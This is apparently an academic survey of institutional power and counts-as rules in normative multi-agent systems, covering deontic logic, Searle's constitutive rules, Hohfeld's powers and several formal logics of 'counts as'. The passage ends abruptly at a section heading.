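# Institutional power and counts-as rules in normative multi-agent systems

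## Institutions, rules and three meanings of "can"

A normative multi-agent system is a group of interacting agents (people, computer programs or both) governed by explicit rules that they are able to break. The field that studies such systems draws on computer science, legal theory and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), and its usual examples are auctions, contracts and formal meetings. Much of the work concerns cases where the effect of an act depends on who performs it, as when a raised hand is a bid from one person but means nothing from another. To represent that difference in a form a computer can reason with, researchers had to define the power to make a bid precisely and distinguish it from the ability to raise a hand and from permission to do so.

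In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) define these systems as ones in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and in which the system specifies how, and how far, agents can change them. They added the second condition because an earlier definition, by Jones and Carmo, gave agents no control over the norms.

Programmers normally make forbidden behaviour impossible, so breakable rules look like a defect to them. Meyer and Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, pointed out that a specification that simply rules out illegal behaviour does not cover what should happen when that behaviour occurs anyway. For example, a library whose rules assumed that every book comes back on time would have no fines for late returns.

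*Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt) describes "open" systems, where different parties build the agents, the agents' goals conflict, and nobody outside can inspect how an agent works. Agents in such a system may fail to follow its norms, or choose not to. Designers can block some forbidden acts, for instance by refusing to transmit an out-of-turn bid, but not all of them. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* (Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich) gives the example of digital markets where the software checks transactions in advance, but fraudulent schemes still get through because some of the fraud happens off the platform. Boella and colleagues therefore treat norms as soft constraints, so the system has to monitor what agents do and may punish violations or reward good behaviour.

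### Brute facts, institutional facts and "counts as"

An institution here is a structure of roles with rules attached, such as a court or a university. A role is a position, such as chair or treasurer, that different people can fill at different times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, tasks and the rules for performing them define these roles, which often differ in authority.

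Most of the vocabulary for what institutions create comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Constitutive Rules*, he distinguishes brute facts, which can exist without any institution, from institutional facts, which cannot. Barry Smith, in his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), explains the distinction by contrasting the planet Earth, which would exist whatever anybody decreed, with Utah, which depends on decrees.

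Searle also distinguished regulative rules from constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs conduct that exists anyway, as a speed limit does, since people would drive fast with or without one. A constitutive rule makes a new form of conduct possible. Davide Grossi and Andrew Jones, in Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, illustrate this by quoting John Rawls on baseball. Without the rules of the game, people could still throw a ball, run, or swing an oddly shaped piece of wood, but they couldn't steal a base, because the same run and slide wouldn't count as stealing one.

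Searle wrote constitutive rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, X is a position in which the king is under attack and no move ends the attack, Y is checkmate, and C is the game of chess. A list of every piece's coordinates would completely describe the brute facts of the board without using the word "checkmate". The role of context is more visible in marriage than in a game. An official's pronouncement counts as marrying a couple under the law of a particular state, but the same words spoken by an actor on stage do not. The X term can itself be an institutional fact. At an auction, for example, a raised hand counts as a bid, and the highest bid at the close counts as a purchase.

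An agent that breaks a regulative rule commits an offence and may be sanctioned. If an attempted act does not satisfy a constitutive rule, the agent has committed no offence, but the act has no effect. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin calls this "nullity".

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1957 that words for institutional facts, such as "claim" and "ownership", refer to nothing but are useful because they reduce the number of rules needed. He illustrated this with a story about a Pacific tribe whose members hold that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. In his view, the word "tû-tû" could be removed, leaving the rule that whoever eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. A middle term becomes useful when there are many facts and consequences. Linking each of n facts directly to each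 of m legal consequences takes n × m rules, while linking them all through one middle term takes n + m. With ten ways of acquiring property and ten consequences of owning it, using the term "ownership" reduces the number of rules from a hundred to twenty.

Grossi and Jones accept the point about economy without endorsing the claim that the words are empty. Philosophers have also disputed whether constitutive rules reduce to regulative rules. Hindriks and Guala argued that they do, and Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replied that they do not. The answer matters little here, because a legal code rewritten without the word "ownership" would still have to specify whose signature transfers the house, which is already a question about institutional power.

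### Ability, permission and institutional power

"She can marry them" has three readings. It may mean that she is able to get to the ceremony and speak the words, that no rule forbids her to do so, or that the couple would be married if she spoke them. The third reading concerns her institutional power, which is the capacity, conferred by an institution's rules, to create or change institutional facts by acting.

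The marriage example goes back to the logician David Makinson's *On the formal representation of rights relations* (1986). In his chapter of Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, Marek Sergot restates the point that an agent can have the power to effect a marriage without having permission to exercise it or being practically able to. A priest still has the power to marry a couple when his bishop has forbidden it and a snowstorm has cut him off from the church. If the road clears and he performs the ceremony anyway, the couple are married, but he is answerable to his bishop for disobeying. If a friend of the couple reads out the same words, they are not married, even if everyone approves, because the friend lacks the power to marry them.

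Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, uses Makinson's test to distinguish permission from power. Someone who acts without permission must expect a sanction, but an act attempted without the necessary power does not count as done. In canon law, for example, Sileno and colleagues note that ordained priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers but are not allowed to use them.

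The test works only if one distinguishes the institutional act from the physical act used to perform it. Artikis and colleagues describe a meeting that the chair closes by banging the table with a wooden mallet. Anybody within reach can bang the table, but doing so closes the meeting only if that person has the power to close it.

| Case | Able? | Permitted? | Empowered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former priest gives a sacrament | Yes | No | Yes |
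| A priest is snowed in on the wedding day, with no ban from his bishop | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bystander bangs the mallet to close a meeting, and no rule forbids it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A smoker lights up in a no-smoking room | Yes | No | No power involved |

Artikis and colleagues find no fixed relation between power and permission. In some societies, agents are always permitted to use the powers they have. In others, an act is permitted if and only if the agent has the power to perform it. In still others, it makes sense to forbid an agent to use a power it has.

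Computing has blurred the meaning of "permission". Operating systems and databases keep lists of which user may read or write which file, and engineers call the entries permissions. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out that a user without an entry is unable to perform the action, rather than prohibited from it. On the paper's analysis, writing a file is already an institutional act, so the entry is closer to a power. Permission in the legal sense is still needed, because a power applies to single actions and the harm may come from combining them. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, an attacker can produce an unauthorized result by combining steps that the system enables individually.

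An agent can also lose its ability while keeping its power, or the reverse, as a process runs. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) models a trader with goods to sell. After selling them, the trader still has the power to sell but no longer has the ability, because no goods are left. If the trader goes bankrupt before the sale, it loses the power but can still hand over the goods.

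### Hohfeld's powers and the operators of deontic logic

Lawyers had a vocabulary for institutional power long before computer scientists did. In 1913 and 1917, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld sorted the many meanings of "a right" into paired positions, each relating two parties. A party with a power can change the other's legal position by acting, and the other has a corresponding liability, which here implies neither fault nor debt. Such powers may be public or private; COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, lists parliament's power to impose a speed limit and a private person's power to conclude a contract of sale. Markovich gives the example of a landowner who exercises a power by selling a parcel, which alters the owner's own claims and privileges over the land. Her other example is jury service. A US state has the power to summon its registered citizens, who have the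 matching liability unless an exemption gives them immunity, but it has no such power over Markovich, who is Hungarian. She warns against conflating Hohfeld's theory with Searle's. Counts-as rules explain how an ordinary utterance becomes a legal act that everyone recognizes, whereas Hohfeld analyzes who can change whose position within the law.

Deontic logicians write OA for "it is obligatory that A", PA for "it is permitted that A" and FA for "it is forbidden that A", and any one of these operators can define the others. A is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory (PA = ¬O¬A, where ¬ means "not"), and forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (FA = O¬A). Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara report in Gabbay and colleagues' handbook that fourteenth-century philosophers already used these equivalences, modelling them on those between necessity and possibility. But while whatever is necessary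 is true, OA can hold when A is false, so the notation can represent violations. Sergot uses a further operator E, for "sees to it that", to show who has to act. If R means that the library book is back by the due date, then OE<sub>b</sub>R means that borrower b ought to see to it that R.

None of these operators expresses institutional power. The logician Stig Kanger, who put Hohfeld's scheme into modal logic, called one of his formulas "power", but that formula, PE<sub>a</sub>A, means only that agent a is permitted to bring A about. It is false for a priest under a bishop's ban, who still has the power. Sergot regrets Kanger's choice of name and accepts that power does not reduce to permission. Logicians needed another connective for "counts as", and Jones and Sergot published the first logic of it in 1996.

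### Validity and two kinds of legitimacy

Artikis and colleagues call an act valid if and only if the agent who performed it had the institutional power to do so at that time. In an auction, for example, a registered bidder's higher bid changes the current price, but the same bid from someone without the power to bid is void and leaves the price unchanged. Lawyers usually also consider how the power was exercised. *Validity and Invalidation* (Contreras, 2024) sets out the common view that a power-holder who fails to meet the conditions for using a power also fails to create a valid act. A designer can accommodate this by writing the conditions into the power, so that the agent holds it only when they are met.

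Validity depends on what the rules confer. Whether anyone ought to accept the rules is a separate question, and "legitimacy" covers two ways of asking it. Descriptive legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* connects with the sociologist Max Weber, concerns people's beliefs about authority. If most Americans believe the Supreme Court has the right to settle constitutional disputes, the Court has descriptive legitimacy, which a pollster could measure.

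A power is normatively legitimate if it is actually rightful, whatever people believe. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2010) explains authority as a right to rule, meaning a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) separates how someone exercises power, and to what end, from why that person is entitled to hold it. In its example, you would manage a friend's money far better than your friend does, but your skill does not entitle you to take over the account. Some theorists resist the separation and count a power as legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on, a view that the example makes harder to defend.

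The same paper mentions the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The courts had the power to apply them under the law of the time, so their verdicts could be valid. Convicting a murderer may also have been the right thing to do, all things considered, even though the state lacked the right to rule.

Formal work sometimes uses "legitimacy" in a much weaker sense. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* calls a configuration "formally institutionally legitimate" when an active power covers everything each agent is immediately able to do. A secret police force could meet that condition if it had a statute for each of its methods.

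Decision-theoretic measures such as POWER and empowerment quantify what an agent can reach, while institutional formalisms record what an institution empowers the agent to do. Do these formalisms provide the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate power that the measures lack?

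## The logic of "counts as"

Material implication, the "if ... then" of elementary logic (A → B), does not adequately represent "A counts as B", because A → B is true whenever A is false. Suppose nobody raises a hand during an auction. Then "if a hand goes up, someone has made a bid" is true, but so is "if a hand goes up, someone has withdrawn a bid", even if the auction has no such rule. Material implication also leaves out the context. A bicycle may count as a vehicle under a park's bylaws but not under the law on motor tax.

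Sileno, Boer and van Engers compare two examples in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*. The rule "bikes count as vehicles" puts one class of things inside another, and a conditional limited to the right context represents it fairly well. The rule "raising a hand counts as making a bid" involves a change over time. The bid still stands after the bidder's hand goes down, so the rule can't simply link the hand's position to the state of the bidding.

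Causation can handle change, but it doesn't fit the bicycle, because nothing happens to a bicycle when it counts as a vehicle. It doesn't fit the bid well either. A raised hand makes a bid only under an auction's rules, which the auction house could change overnight, while a switch lights a lamp regardless of what people have agreed. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard therefore distinguish causing from counting as within a single logic in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*.

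Sileno and colleagues suggest that institutional facts "supervene" on brute facts, meaning that the institutional facts cannot differ unless the brute facts differ too. They compare this to beauty in painting. The paint neither defines nor causes a picture's beauty, yet two physically identical pictures could not differ in beauty for the same observer in the same state of mind. They leave open how supervenience can account for people changing an institution's own rules. A logic is also still needed to determine which institutional facts follow from which brute ones, since supervenience doesn't specify this.

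### The Jones and Sergot connective

In *A formal characterisation of institutionalised power* (1996), Jones and Sergot wrote A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B for "A counts as B in institution s". The subscript matters because one act can have different effects in different institutions. Adam, Louis and Demolombe (2008), in *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics*, give the example of a nod, which means "yes" in French gestural language and "no" in Bulgarian. Yamada, in *Count-as Conditionals*, complains that recent work pays too little attention to the difference between a particular context and a type of context. In the auction example, s might be auctions in general or one particular sale.

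Jones and Sergot added an operator, D<sub>s</sub>, for what holds according to the institution. They read D<sub>s</sub>A as "it is a constraint of institution s that A". Adam and colleagues read it as "it is official in s that A", and think of it as an entry in the institution's register. It obeys two axioms, and every logical truth is official:

- **K:** D<sub>s</sub>(A → B) → (D<sub>s</sub>A → D<sub>s</sub>B). If an implication and its antecedent are both official, so is its consequent.
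- **D:** ¬D<sub>s</sub>⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. No contradiction is official.

No axiom leads from D<sub>s</sub>A to A, so a register can list a dead man as living, and none leads from A to D<sub>s</sub>A, so a death can go unregistered.

The connective has three axioms, and logically equivalent formulas can replace each other on either side of it:

- **CC:** ((A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B) ∧ (A ⇒<sub>s</sub> C)) → (A ⇒<sub>s</sub> (B ∧ C)). If raising a hand counts as bidding and also counts as accepting the conditions of sale, it counts as doing both.
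- **CA:** ((A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B) ∧ (C ⇒<sub>s</sub> B)) → ((A ∨ C) ⇒<sub>s</sub> B). If raising a hand counts as bidding and calling out a price counts as bidding, then doing one or the other counts as bidding.
- **S:** ((A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B) ∧ (B ⇒<sub>s</sub> C)) → (A ⇒<sub>s</sub> C). If raising a hand counts as bidding and bidding counts as making an offer to buy, then raising a hand counts as making an offer to buy.

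Grossi and Jones point out that CC and CA capture the conciseness that Ross found in words like "ownership". CA combines the many ways of acquiring property into one antecedent, and CC combines the many consequences of owning it into one consequent.

Jones and Sergot left out weakening of the consequent, the step from "A counts as B" to "A counts as B or C". Sileno and colleagues quote their reason. If an officiant's words count as a means of guaranteeing that a couple is married, weakening would make them also count as a means of guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the couple is married, which Jones and Sergot found bizarre. D<sub>s</sub> does allow weakening, so once the marriage is official, the disjunction about Nixon is official too, but the officiant's words do not count as bringing it about.

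### From a rule and a fact to an institutional fact

So far the axioms do not connect ⇒<sub>s</sub> with D<sub>s</sub>. Two further axioms do this:

- **SD:** (A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B) → D<sub>s</sub>(A → B). If A counts as B, the corresponding implication is official.
- **SC:** (A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B) → (A → D<sub>s</sub>A). If A counts as something in s and A happens, then it is official in s that A happened.

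Let p be "the officer pronounces the couple married" and m be "the couple is married". The rule is p ⇒<sub>s</sub> m, and the officer has in fact spoken, so p is true. The marriage then follows in three steps:

1. By SC, p → D<sub>s</sub>p. Since p is true, D<sub>s</sub>p.
2. By SD, D<sub>s</sub>(p → m).
3. By K, D<sub>s</sub>p and D<sub>s</sub>(p → m) together give D<sub>s</sub>m.

Grossi and Jones call this pattern institutional detachment. The conclusion is D<sub>s</sub>m rather than plain m, so institutions can disagree without contradiction. For example, the same nod can be officially a "yes" in the French convention and officially not a "yes" in the Bulgarian one.

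The simpler formula D<sub>s</sub>p → D<sub>s</sub>m cannot replace the connective in every rule. Adam and colleagues note that p ⇒<sub>s</sub> m implies this formula, but the reverse does not hold. If no officer's pronouncement is on record, D<sub>s</sub>p is false and D<sub>s</sub>p → D<sub>s</sub>m is true for any m, so the problem with the auctioneer and the bishop recurs.

The derivation works for every s. Adam and colleagues let s be any set of rules and facts that a group adopts, such as a national law, a business contract or the rules of a game. Under that definition, a smuggling ring is also an institution. If holding the ledger counts as being treasurer in the ring, and Tom holds the ledger, then it is official in the ring that Tom is treasurer. No axiom requires the ring to have a right to appoint treasurers, so the logic represents validity relative to an institution but not the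 institution's entitlement to rule.

### Three readings of "counts as"

Jones and Sergot started from axioms that seemed plausible and looked at what followed. *The many faces of counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2008) started from the simple view that counts-as statements classify things. Saying that bicycles count as vehicles, for example, classifies bicycles as vehicles. The paper then separated three readings that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech.

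Their definitions use a set of possible situations, of which a context c picks out some. [c]A means that A is true in every situation in c, [−c]A that it is true in every situation outside c, and [U]A that it is true in every situation of any kind. "A counts as B in c" can then mean any of the following:

- **Contextual classification:** [c](A → B). Every A-situation in c is a B-situation.
- **Proper contextual classification:** [c](A → B) ∧ ¬[U](A → B). The classification holds in c and fails somewhere else, so it is particular to c.
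- **Constitutive rule:** A → B is a proper contextual classification and also belongs to a set of rules Γ that defines c. Γ defines c when [c]Γ ∧ [−c]¬Γ, that is, when all its rules hold throughout c and at least one of them fails in every situation outside c.

Sileno and colleagues report an example of Grossi's that shows the difference. A normative system has the rule that conveyances transporting people or goods count as vehicles, which is constitutive because it is one of the rules that make up the system. Bicycles are such conveyances in any context, so "bicycles count as conveyances" is a classification but not a proper one. Together, these two statements imply that "bicycles count as vehicles". This is a proper classification because it depends on the system, but it is not a constitutive rule if none of the system's rules mention bicycles. A park keeper who turns away a cyclist under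 a "no vehicles" sign is relying on this derived statement.

Grossi later added an "ascriptive" reading, in which the rule also introduces a new concept. Formally, the classification holds in context c but would stop holding there if one "forgot" the vocabulary of the consequent. Grossi and Jones still list the creation of new words as an open problem, because constitutive rules seem to add to a language, whereas a logic normally starts with a fixed one.

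On the classificatory approach, if the officer pronounces the couple married in a situation that belongs to c, the conclusion is m itself, without D<sub>s</sub> in front of it. If the situation lies outside c, nothing follows. In the Jones and Sergot system, the fact p and the counts-as statement are enough for a conclusion, whereas Grossi and colleagues also need the premise that the rules in Γ are in force.

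I would be wrong to treat that premise as a technicality, but the logic has little to say about it.

The formula is the same whether Γ is in force because a parliament passed it or because an armed group imposed it. Lorini and colleagues replace the premise with one about what an institution's members accept.

The classificatory approach also makes disagreement between institutions harder to represent. For example, a nod counts as "yes" in France but not in Bulgaria. If "yes" is a single proposition, a situation in which a Frenchman nods to a Bulgarian cannot belong to both contexts without contradiction. A modeller has to put it in one context or use a different word for "yes" in each, while the Jones and Sergot system can record that the same nod counts as "yes" in one institution and not in the other.

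### Constitutive norms as rules that generate facts

In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre model constitutive and regulative norms together because a legal code contains both. They describe the normative system as if it were an agent. Its regulative norms are its goals, and its constitutive norms are its "belief rules", which take facts as input and produce institutional facts. A counts as B in context C if the system's belief rules yield B from A and C together. B must be an institutional fact, but A can be brute or institutional, so the output of one rule can be the input of another.

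Their example is a society where fencing a field makes it the fencer's property. One way to write the law uses regulative norms only:

- Nobody may enter a fenced field, and anyone who does so commits a violation and faces a sanction.
- As an exception, people may enter a fenced field beside a river.

The other way puts a constitutive norm in between:

- A fenced field counts as property, unless it lies beside a river.
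- Nobody may enter property, and anyone who does so commits a violation and faces a sanction.

Boella and van der Torre show that the two codes produce the same violations in the same situations, but the second is easier to amend. To protect inherited fields, a legislature using the second code only has to add a rule that an inherited field counts as property. The ban on trespass stays as it was. Boella and van der Torre compare this to abstract data types in programming, where a programmer can change how a type works internally without rewriting the programs that use it. The second code requires an extra layer of rules, which is worthwhile when many regulative norms share the same conditions or when the law changes often.

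The two codes may also give different results when new norms are added. Under the first, a riverside field is property that people may enter. Under the second, it is not property, so later norms about selling or taxing property will not apply to it.

To work out what the law requires, the model first applies the constitutive norms to the brute facts. It then applies the regulative norms to both the brute facts and the resulting institutional facts. The second step needs the brute facts again because the constitutive norms do not return them. For example, given "the field is fenced", they produce only "the field is property".

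### Rules with exceptions

In the Jones and Sergot system, the consequences of a counts-as statement follow without exception. Gelati and colleagues objected to this, and Boella and van der Torre explain the objection with the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as making a bid. If someone raises a hand to scratch his head, it still follows that he has made an official bid, and no further information can remove that conclusion.

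Governatori and Rotolo's version, which Grossi and Jones summarize, uses defeasible logic, a logic in which new information can defeat a conclusion. A theory in this logic has a set of facts, a set of rules and a ranking of the rules for when they conflict. Strict rules have conclusions that nothing can defeat, defeasible rules have conclusions that can be defeated, and "defeaters" only block other rules. Counts-as statements are defeasible rules. Grossi and Jones adapt an example in which the couple threatens to kill the officer who is marrying them (d):

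- r<sub>1</sub>: if p, then m (the pronouncement makes them married).
- r<sub>2</sub>: if p and d, then ¬m (a pronouncement under threat of death does not).
- r<sub>2</sub> outranks r<sub>1</sub>.

From p alone, m follows. From p and d, both rules apply, r<sub>2</sub> wins, and the couple is not married.

Adding r<sub>2</sub> to the Jones and Sergot system as a second counts-as statement would not work. If p and d were both true, detachment would give D<sub>s</sub>m from one rule and D<sub>s</sub>¬m from the other, which axiom D rules out. The drafter would instead have to rewrite the original rule as "a pronouncement without a threat counts as a marriage", and again for every later exception. Governatori and Rotolo's system avoids this rewriting and, according to Grossi and Jones, is computationally tractable.

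Everyday rules often have such exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that works with defeasible norms, gives the example that taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager.

The example of the threatened officer also shows how people can build a concern about the abuse of power into one of these logics. Coercion makes the marriage void only because somebody wrote r<sub>2</sub> and ranked it above r<sub>1</sub>. If the couple controlled the rules, they could reverse the ranking, and the marriage would then be valid in the logic.

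### Where the systems disagree

The systems differ in four properties. Reflexivity means that A counts as A. Transitivity is axiom S above. Under strengthening of the antecedent, "A counts as B" implies "A and C counts as B". Under contraposition, "A counts as B" implies "not-B counts as not-A".

Grossi and Jones compare the modal systems on the first three properties. The entries for contraposition, constitutive rules and the two rule-based systems follow from the definitions above. "No" means the system does not guarantee the property, though a designer may still add particular instances of it.

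| System | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Strengthening | Contraposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Sergot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Contextual classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proper contextual classification | No | No | No | Yes |
| Constitutive rule | No | No | No | No |
| Gelati and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boella and van der Torre | No | Unless a stronger rule conflicts | Unless a stronger rule conflicts | No |
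| Governatori and Rotolo | No | Unless defeated | Unless defeated | No |

**Reflexivity.** If "counts as" expresses classification, "a bicycle counts as a bicycle" is true and harmless. Boella and van der Torre accepted reflexivity in earlier work but later rejected it because of cases like the fence. A fence is a brute fact and property is a legal category, so "a fenced field counts as a fenced field" would put a brute fact among the legal categories. Proper classification also excludes reflexivity, but because A → A is true in every context and so is never particular to one. Jones and Sergot do without reflexivity too, but their axiom SC still makes the fence official once it counts as something.

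Jones and Sergot's counterexample to strengthening the antecedent of a counts-as rule involves influence. Suppose x has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual R, and y persuades x to perform it. With E for "sees to it that", x's act is E<sub>x</sub>R and y's is E<sub>y</sub>E<sub>x</sub>R. The second entails the first, so it is a stronger antecedent. If E<sub>x</sub>R counts as marrying the couple, strengthening would make E<sub>y</sub>E<sub>x</sub>R count as marrying them too, and y would appear to have the power to marry people. Jones and Sergot object that "institutional power is not transferable in that way".

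The example is a counterexample for anyone who, like Jones and Sergot, wants to use the conditional to work out who holds a power. It is not a problem for someone who only wants to classify situations, because every situation in which y gets x to perform the ritual is one in which the couple ends up married, just as every red bicycle is a vehicle if every bicycle is.

Jones and Sergot accept **transitivity** based on Alvin Goldman's work on "conventional generation", in which performing one act amounts, by convention, to performing another. Artosi and colleagues criticize it, according to Boella and van der Torre. Transitivity can give the wrong result, as with the man scratching his head. Raising a hand to scratch one's head counts as raising a hand, and raising a hand counts as bidding, so by transitivity raising a hand to scratch one's head counts as bidding.

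The weak point is the first step, that A and C counts as A. Deriving it requires reflexivity (A and C counts as A and C) and weakening of the consequent (so A and C counts as A). Jones and Sergot's logic has neither rule, so it can keep transitivity while rejecting strengthening of the antecedent. The logic of Gelati and colleagues has both, so it must give up transitivity to allow exceptions. Grossi and Jones read their conditional as "X is classified as Y in C, modulo exceptions".

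Proper classification is not transitive, even without exceptions, because it requires that a classification hold in a particular context but not everywhere. Suppose that under a park's bylaws bicycles count as vehicles and vehicles count as physical objects. Both are proper classifications because neither holds everywhere. In finance, for example, an investment vehicle can be a company, which is not a physical object. But a bicycle is a physical object everywhere, so "bicycles count as physical objects" is not a proper classification.

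**Contraposition.** By contraposition, if raising a hand counts as bidding, then not bidding counts as not raising a hand. An auction's rules can make a raised hand count as a bid, but they can't stop anyone from raising a hand. In Boella and van der Torre's system, the contraposed statement can't be a counts-as statement because its consequent is a brute fact. On the classificatory reading, it means only that, within the auction, situations without a bid are situations without a raised hand, which is true whenever the original rule holds without exception.

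Gelati and colleagues have another reason to do without contraposition, because combined with weakening of the consequent it would bring back strengthening of the antecedent. Contraposing "A counts as B" gives "not-B counts as not-A". Weakening the consequent gives "not-B counts as not both A and C", and contraposing again gives "A and C counts as B". The man scratching his head would then count as bidding again.

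## From rules to powers held by people in roles

Most of the counts-as rules so far have linked one state of affairs to another, as when a fenced field counts as property. A rule that gives somebody a power has to link one action to another, so Jones and Sergot put the operator E ("sees to it that", or "brings it about that") on both sides of their connective. As Herzig and colleagues report, the formula for x's power in institution s is:

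E<sub>x</sub>A ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>x</sub>B

An agent x has the institutional power to bring about B by bringing about A if, in institution s, x's bringing about A counts as x's bringing about B.

E<sub>x</sub>A implies A, so the operator covers only successful action. In *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo list two further principles that almost all versions of the operator share: nobody brings about a logical truth, and anyone who brings about A and brings about B brings about both. The operator does not represent means or motives. In his chapter of Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, Sergot notes that x may act unintentionally or unknowingly, so a manager who signs a form without reading it has still signed it.

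The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Sileno and colleagues cite, held that a legal power has three dimensions: who qualifies to hold it, how the holder must exercise it, and which rights and duties the holder can create or change. In the formula, A covers how the holder exercises the power, and B covers the effect. The qualification is usually a role, which a modeller has to add to the formula.

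### Who can bind the employer

In Jones and Sergot's own example, a head of department signs a purchase agreement and thereby obliges the employer to pay. Let h be the head, e the employer and s the organisation's rules. The employer's obligation is OE<sub>e</sub>paid, "it is obligatory that e brings it about that the supplier is paid". One way to attach the power to the role is a rule for every agent x:

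D<sub>s</sub>head(x) → (E<sub>x</sub>signed ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>x</sub>OE<sub>e</sub>paid)

If it is official that x is head, x's signing counts as x's obliging the employer to pay. The debt then follows in three steps:

1. It is official that h is head, so E<sub>h</sub>signed ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>h</sub>OE<sub>e</sub>paid.
2. The head signs, so E<sub>h</sub>signed is true. Institutional detachment gives D<sub>s</sub>E<sub>h</sub>OE<sub>e</sub>paid.
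3. Whatever h brings about is the case. That is a logical truth and therefore official, so axiom K gives D<sub>s</sub>OE<sub>e</sub>paid.

It is now official that the employer must pay. The third step depends on Jones and Sergot's version of D<sub>s</sub>. In Governatori and Rotolo's preferred version, logical truths are not automatically official, and the step needs a separate axiom, D<sub>s</sub>E<sub>x</sub>A → D<sub>s</sub>A.

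Suppose a clerk, c, signs instead. E<sub>c</sub>signed is true, but the clerk is not officially head, so no counts-as statement connects her signature with a debt, and the employer owes nothing. She has committed no offence unless a separate rule forbids clerks to sign. Forging the head's name would not help her, because E<sub>h</sub>signed would still be false. Governatori and Rotolo use a second operator, H<sub>x</sub>, for "x attempts to bring it about that". Bringing something about implies attempting it, but an attempt can fail. The clerk's signature is a void attempt to oblige the employer.

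The organisation could let her succeed by adopting another rule. Sileno and colleagues mention Jones and Sergot's example of a department where a secretary's signature counts as her boss's. That rule has a different agent on each side, E<sub>c</sub>signed ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>h</sub>signed, and her signature then binds the employer by transitivity, through the head's power.

Suppose the finance director has frozen spending and forbidden the head to sign, so that O¬E<sub>h</sub>signed holds. The head signs anyway. All three steps still hold, since none of them has a premise about permission, so the employer owes the money even though the head has broken a rule. To make signatures during the freeze have no effect, the finance director needed to change the counts-as rule, for instance by adding the condition that no freeze is in force.

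### A logic with separate physical and institutional facts

Jones and Sergot's notation does not distinguish physical facts, such as the signature, from institutional ones, such as the debt. Herzig and colleagues build that distinction into the language of their dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about how actions change what is true. They classify every basic fact as physical or institutional, and they represent an action as setting a fact to true or false. Agents can set only physical facts directly. An agent's ability to do something is a physical fact, while holding a role is an institutional one.

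"Causes" links one physical change to another, as when shooting Joe causes his death. "Counts as" links a physical or institutional change to an institutional one, and always for a particular role. When an agent acts, the model changes as follows:

1. If the agent is physically unable to perform the action, the agent achieves nothing by it.
2. Otherwise the physical fact changes, together with every physical fact whose change it causes.
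3. For each role the agent holds, the institutional facts change as the counts-as rules for that role dictate.

When the clerk signs, step 2 leaves the same ink on the paper as when the head signs. Step 3 produces no debt because the clerk does not hold the head's role. The finance director's ban does not appear in any of the steps.

Causal and counts-as relations also combine. If pressing a key causes a signature to print, and the signature counts as an order when a head of department produces it, then pressing the key also counts as an order.

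Herzig and colleagues illustrate the logic with farmers who irrigate their fields near Thirstytown. There are three water basins, one of which supplies the town's drinking water. If the local policeman puts up a "no pumping" sign at a basin, this counts as withdrawing everyone's permission to pump there. The farmers can still physically pump, because the pipes are still connected. A farmer who put up the same sign would not change anyone's permissions. By contrast, pumping from basin 1 lowers the water in nearby basin 2 whoever does it, because that effect is causal.

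Their formal definition of power fits ordinary usage less well. An agent has the institutional power to achieve an institutional fact φ, using a given set of actions, if φ already holds or if the agent would make φ true by performing one of those actions. An agent can't achieve anything by an action it is unable to perform, so a head who breaks her wrist loses her power to sign orders until it heals. And once the employer owes the money, everybody, including the clerk, has the "power" to make the employer owe it. The informal definition earlier in the same paper avoids both results, because it says that a role-holder has the power to do one action by doing another if the second, performed in that role, counts as the first.

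The same physical change also cannot count as making an institutional fact true in one role and false in another, even if different people hold the roles. If a stamp on a form opens a case when a clerk applies it and closes the case when an auditor does, the modeller has to describe two different stamps.

In return, checking whether a formula can be true is no harder than in propositional logic, since the problem is NP-complete in both. Herzig and colleagues use formulas about choices between actions to analyze what an agent can achieve through a series of actions. Allowing these formulas makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which is generally believed to be harder.

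In a model by Oren and colleagues, each power comes with a list of the roles whose holders can use it. For example, a professor can oblige a student to write a conference paper. This is an easier way to attach powers to roles, but Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticize it for leaving out the part that needs explaining, which is what exercising a power involves. The meaning of "can" in the model depends entirely on the reader's understanding of English.

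### Why permission is not enough

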